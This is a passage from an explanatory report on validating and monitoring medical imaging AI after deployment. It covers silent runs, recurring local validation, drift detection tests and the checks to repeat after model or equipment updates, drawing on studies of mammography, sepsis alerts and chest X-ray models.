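A silent run can also reveal a bad threshold in a model that ranks patients well. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations and then ran it silently at 12 sites in London. The AUC was 0.98 in both tests, using comparable definitions of cancer. But the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the threshold on images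 from 2016, and the silent run took place in 2023. After about two weeks they changed the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. At the second service, it still recalled about twice as many women as the first reader.

The older data had contained a hint, since the system's recall rate was 10.9% on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% on its older one. A specification that covered new machines would have required the team to investigate the difference before going to London.

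Smaller losses than in these two cases seem to be common. *DEPLOYR* reports that 12 models that predict laboratory results generally had an AUC several points lower in silent trials than on stored data. This may be because some information that looked available in the stored records was missing when the live model needed it. *DEPLOYR* recommends using the silent results to make the final decision about going live.

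### Repeated local validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose making a version of step 3 the main test. Each hospital would validate a model on its own patients before installing it and then again at intervals. It would start with its past records, continue with a silent period and, if necessary, fine-tune the model on the data it has collected.

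Youssef and colleagues argue against relying on one external validation because researchers often pick the external dataset for its availability, so it may not resemble any of the hospitals that later buy the model. The dataset also covers only one period, and testing on it can't show whether the model is useful, because that depends on what local staff do with the output. They add that some models should not work equally well everywhere. A model that predicts readmission relies partly on how a hospital delivers care, so they would question how it could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

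This argument is strongest for models that use such operational data. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals, so Wong and colleagues recommend local validation. They note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without it. For a model that reads X-rays, more of the relevant information is the same across hospitals, although X-ray machines differ.

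The first objection is the radiologist time required. If two radiologists each spend three minutes on each of the 400 X-rays in step 3, one round takes 40 hours. 100 hospitals would spend 4,000 hours a year even if each repeated the test only annually. With external validation, by contrast, many buyers can share one study.

Another problem is that small hospitals take longer to notice a drop in sensitivity. A hospital needs about 85 patients with pneumonia to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80%. The hospital in the plan would see that many in nearly nine weeks, but one with two cases a week would need about ten months, and by then the model or the scanner may have changed again.

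For some diseases, it also takes a long time to learn whether the system was right. In Kelly and colleagues' study of past mammograms, the system's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers that the original screening had found, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers found during 39 months of follow-up. A hospital that wants a local result within three months will get something like the first figure, which greatly overstates the system's sensitivity.

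Youssef and colleagues' article is a two-page argument with no experiment comparing the two approaches. Local validation looks more useful as an addition than as a replacement. A hospital needs some evidence from elsewhere before it spends 40 hours on a product, and a small hospital will always depend partly on other hospitals' results. Fine-tuning the model also creates a new version, and the earlier stress tests may no longer apply to it.

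### Monitoring after release

Once the flags go live, a hospital can monitor input drift, output drift and performance. Input drift is a change in the X-rays or patients, such as a rise in portable images. Output drift is a change in the model's results, such as flagging 22 patients a week instead of 13. The hospital can see both kinds of drift immediately. Performance matters most, but the hospital can measure it only after it knows which patients had pneumonia.

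In the pneumonia model's intended use, a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, so the hospital can compare flags with reports with little extra work. But the radiologist has seen the flag and may have followed it, so a second radiologist who can't see the flags should re-read a random sample. When software reports X-rays on its own, there are no radiologists' reports to compare with. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could then report a random selection of the images the software called normal. This would find misses slowly. The plan's hospital would have about one missed pneumonia among 37 cleared X-rays a week, so re-reading 10 of them each week would find a miss about once every four weeks.

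Few makers of medical AI seem to plan for monitoring it after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-release surveillance plan.

Drift tests are attractive because they need no diagnoses. In a typical one, a network first compresses each X-ray into a list of numbers. The program then compares a reference period with recent weeks by calculating

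D = ‖mean φ(reference) − mean φ(recent)‖²,

where φ transforms each list so that the averages also reflect the spread and shape of the data. To judge whether D is larger than chance would produce, the program pools the images and shuffles them into two new groups, say 999 times. If b of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as D, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. For output drift, the same test uses the model's scores instead of the images.

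Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried such tests on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto. The tests needed many images. With 4,000 images per group, a combined test of images and scores detected the change when the researchers replaced 40% of the recent sample with X-rays of men. With 500, it missed even a 50% replacement. The hospital in the plan would need 80 weeks to collect 4,000 X-rays. The test also detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in those over 65 to detect a change.

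### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

When COVID-19 reached the hospitals in Kore and colleagues' study, the drift test raised an alarm after some delay, but the model's average AUC hardly changed. That stable average doesn't show that the model worked well for the new patients, because it covered 14 findings that labelling software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not among them.

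Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, produced a cleaner example. Their chest X-ray models compress each image into a list h of 1,024 numbers, and the last layer turns it into scores:

z = Wh + b.

If Wδ = 0, adding δ to the compressed image h changes h but leaves every score the same. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor of the compressed images raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the scores never did. When the researchers altered the X-rays themselves, for example by blurring them or changing their brightness, the first monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the second in 52%. Neither model met the researchers' own standard for accuracy on these X-rays, so the results are better evidence about monitors than about clinical models.

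A model can also become more harmful without setting off an alarm. If the hospital adopts a broader definition of pneumonia, the model misses more patients, but no test of its inputs or outputs can detect this because the X-rays and scores stay the same.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model as the pandemic began. The model raised alerts for 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, and for 21% three weeks after it. An output monitor would certainly have detected this increase. But the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had 35% fewer patients, so the share would have risen to 14% even if the number of alerts had stayed the same. The remaining patients were also sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, though the researchers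 did not measure accuracy. The University of Michigan still paused the alerts after nurses complained, which was reasonable because the total number of alerts across the 24 hospitals had risen by 43% and someone had to respond to each one.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic. One outlines arteries in the neck and brain on CT scans. During 2024 it increasingly failed to produce any output, but the running average of failures stayed below 5% and no alarm went off. Staff reported individual failures that seemed unrelated. Only the annual review showed that most came from a new type of scanner, whose images were often too large or too finely sliced. When the algorithm failed, the median time for a specialist to prepare the images rose from 19 minutes to 44. Grouping the failures by scanner every month might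 have exposed the cause much earlier. Mayo's monitoring now includes an alert when a new scanner model appears.

Another Mayo algorithm stopped receiving scans because someone had changed a text label on the scanner. A drift test would have missed this, because it compares the images that arrive and none did. Cook and colleagues noticed because a weekly email listed how often each algorithm had run. This monitor takes fewer resources than any other in this section, and it is perhaps the first one a hospital should set up.

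Averages can also hide harm to particular patients. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicts death in hospital. An upgrade to a heart test at two hospitals caused no detectable drift. At another hospital, the monitor detected changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests, and the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

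Hospitals should therefore treat a drift alarm as a reason to check performance sooner than planned. They should also check on a fixed schedule, because some harmful changes set off no alarm. Drift data can also show when the mix of images used in those checks needs updating. Suppose a model finds 91% of pneumonias on X-rays from fixed machines and 50% on those from portable ones. A monthly audit using 90 fixed and 10 portable images from patients with pneumonia will show a sensitivity of about 87%. If the hospital starts taking half of these patients' X-rays on portable machines and nobody updates the audit, it will still show 87% when the true figure is about 70%.

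### Tests to repeat after an update

The company doesn't have to repeat the whole plan after every change.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | All stress tests; clinical validation with some new patients; a short silent run |
| Decision threshold only | Every sensitivity, specificity and flag count, recalculated from stored scores |
| X-ray machine or its software | Comparison of old and new images; flag counts; a check against diagnoses |
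| File format or data feed | The same X-rays through the old and new routes, to see whether the scores match |
| Definition of pneumonia | Clinical validation and calibration with the new reference standard |

A retrained model needs the most work, because it can have new weaknesses even if its overall accuracy stays the same. The company should run both versions on the same X-rays and count the cases where they disagree. If the new version finds 273 of 300 pneumonias instead of 270, it may have found 15 new cases but missed 12 that the old version caught. A radiologist should look at those 12, particularly if most come from one X-ray machine.

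The old test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a company that picks the best of ten versions by testing them on the same 1,000 X-rays has used those X-rays for tuning. The table therefore specifies new patients.

Changes to the equipment are easier to miss because the model stays the same. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* compared models for breast ultrasound before and after an update to the imaging software. Some performed well on the new images and others did not. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 machines in the UK, found that processing software and settings varied between sites and over time. The audit did not measure how this variation affects AI. A hospital that doesn't record such changes will struggle to explain a sudden rise in the number of scans its AI flags.

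When performance falls, retraining may be the wrong response. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause first and keeping a plan for returning to the previous version. If Kwong and colleagues had retrained their kidney model on the new files, they might never have learned that the file format was the problem, and the model could have failed again at another hospital that used JPEGs.
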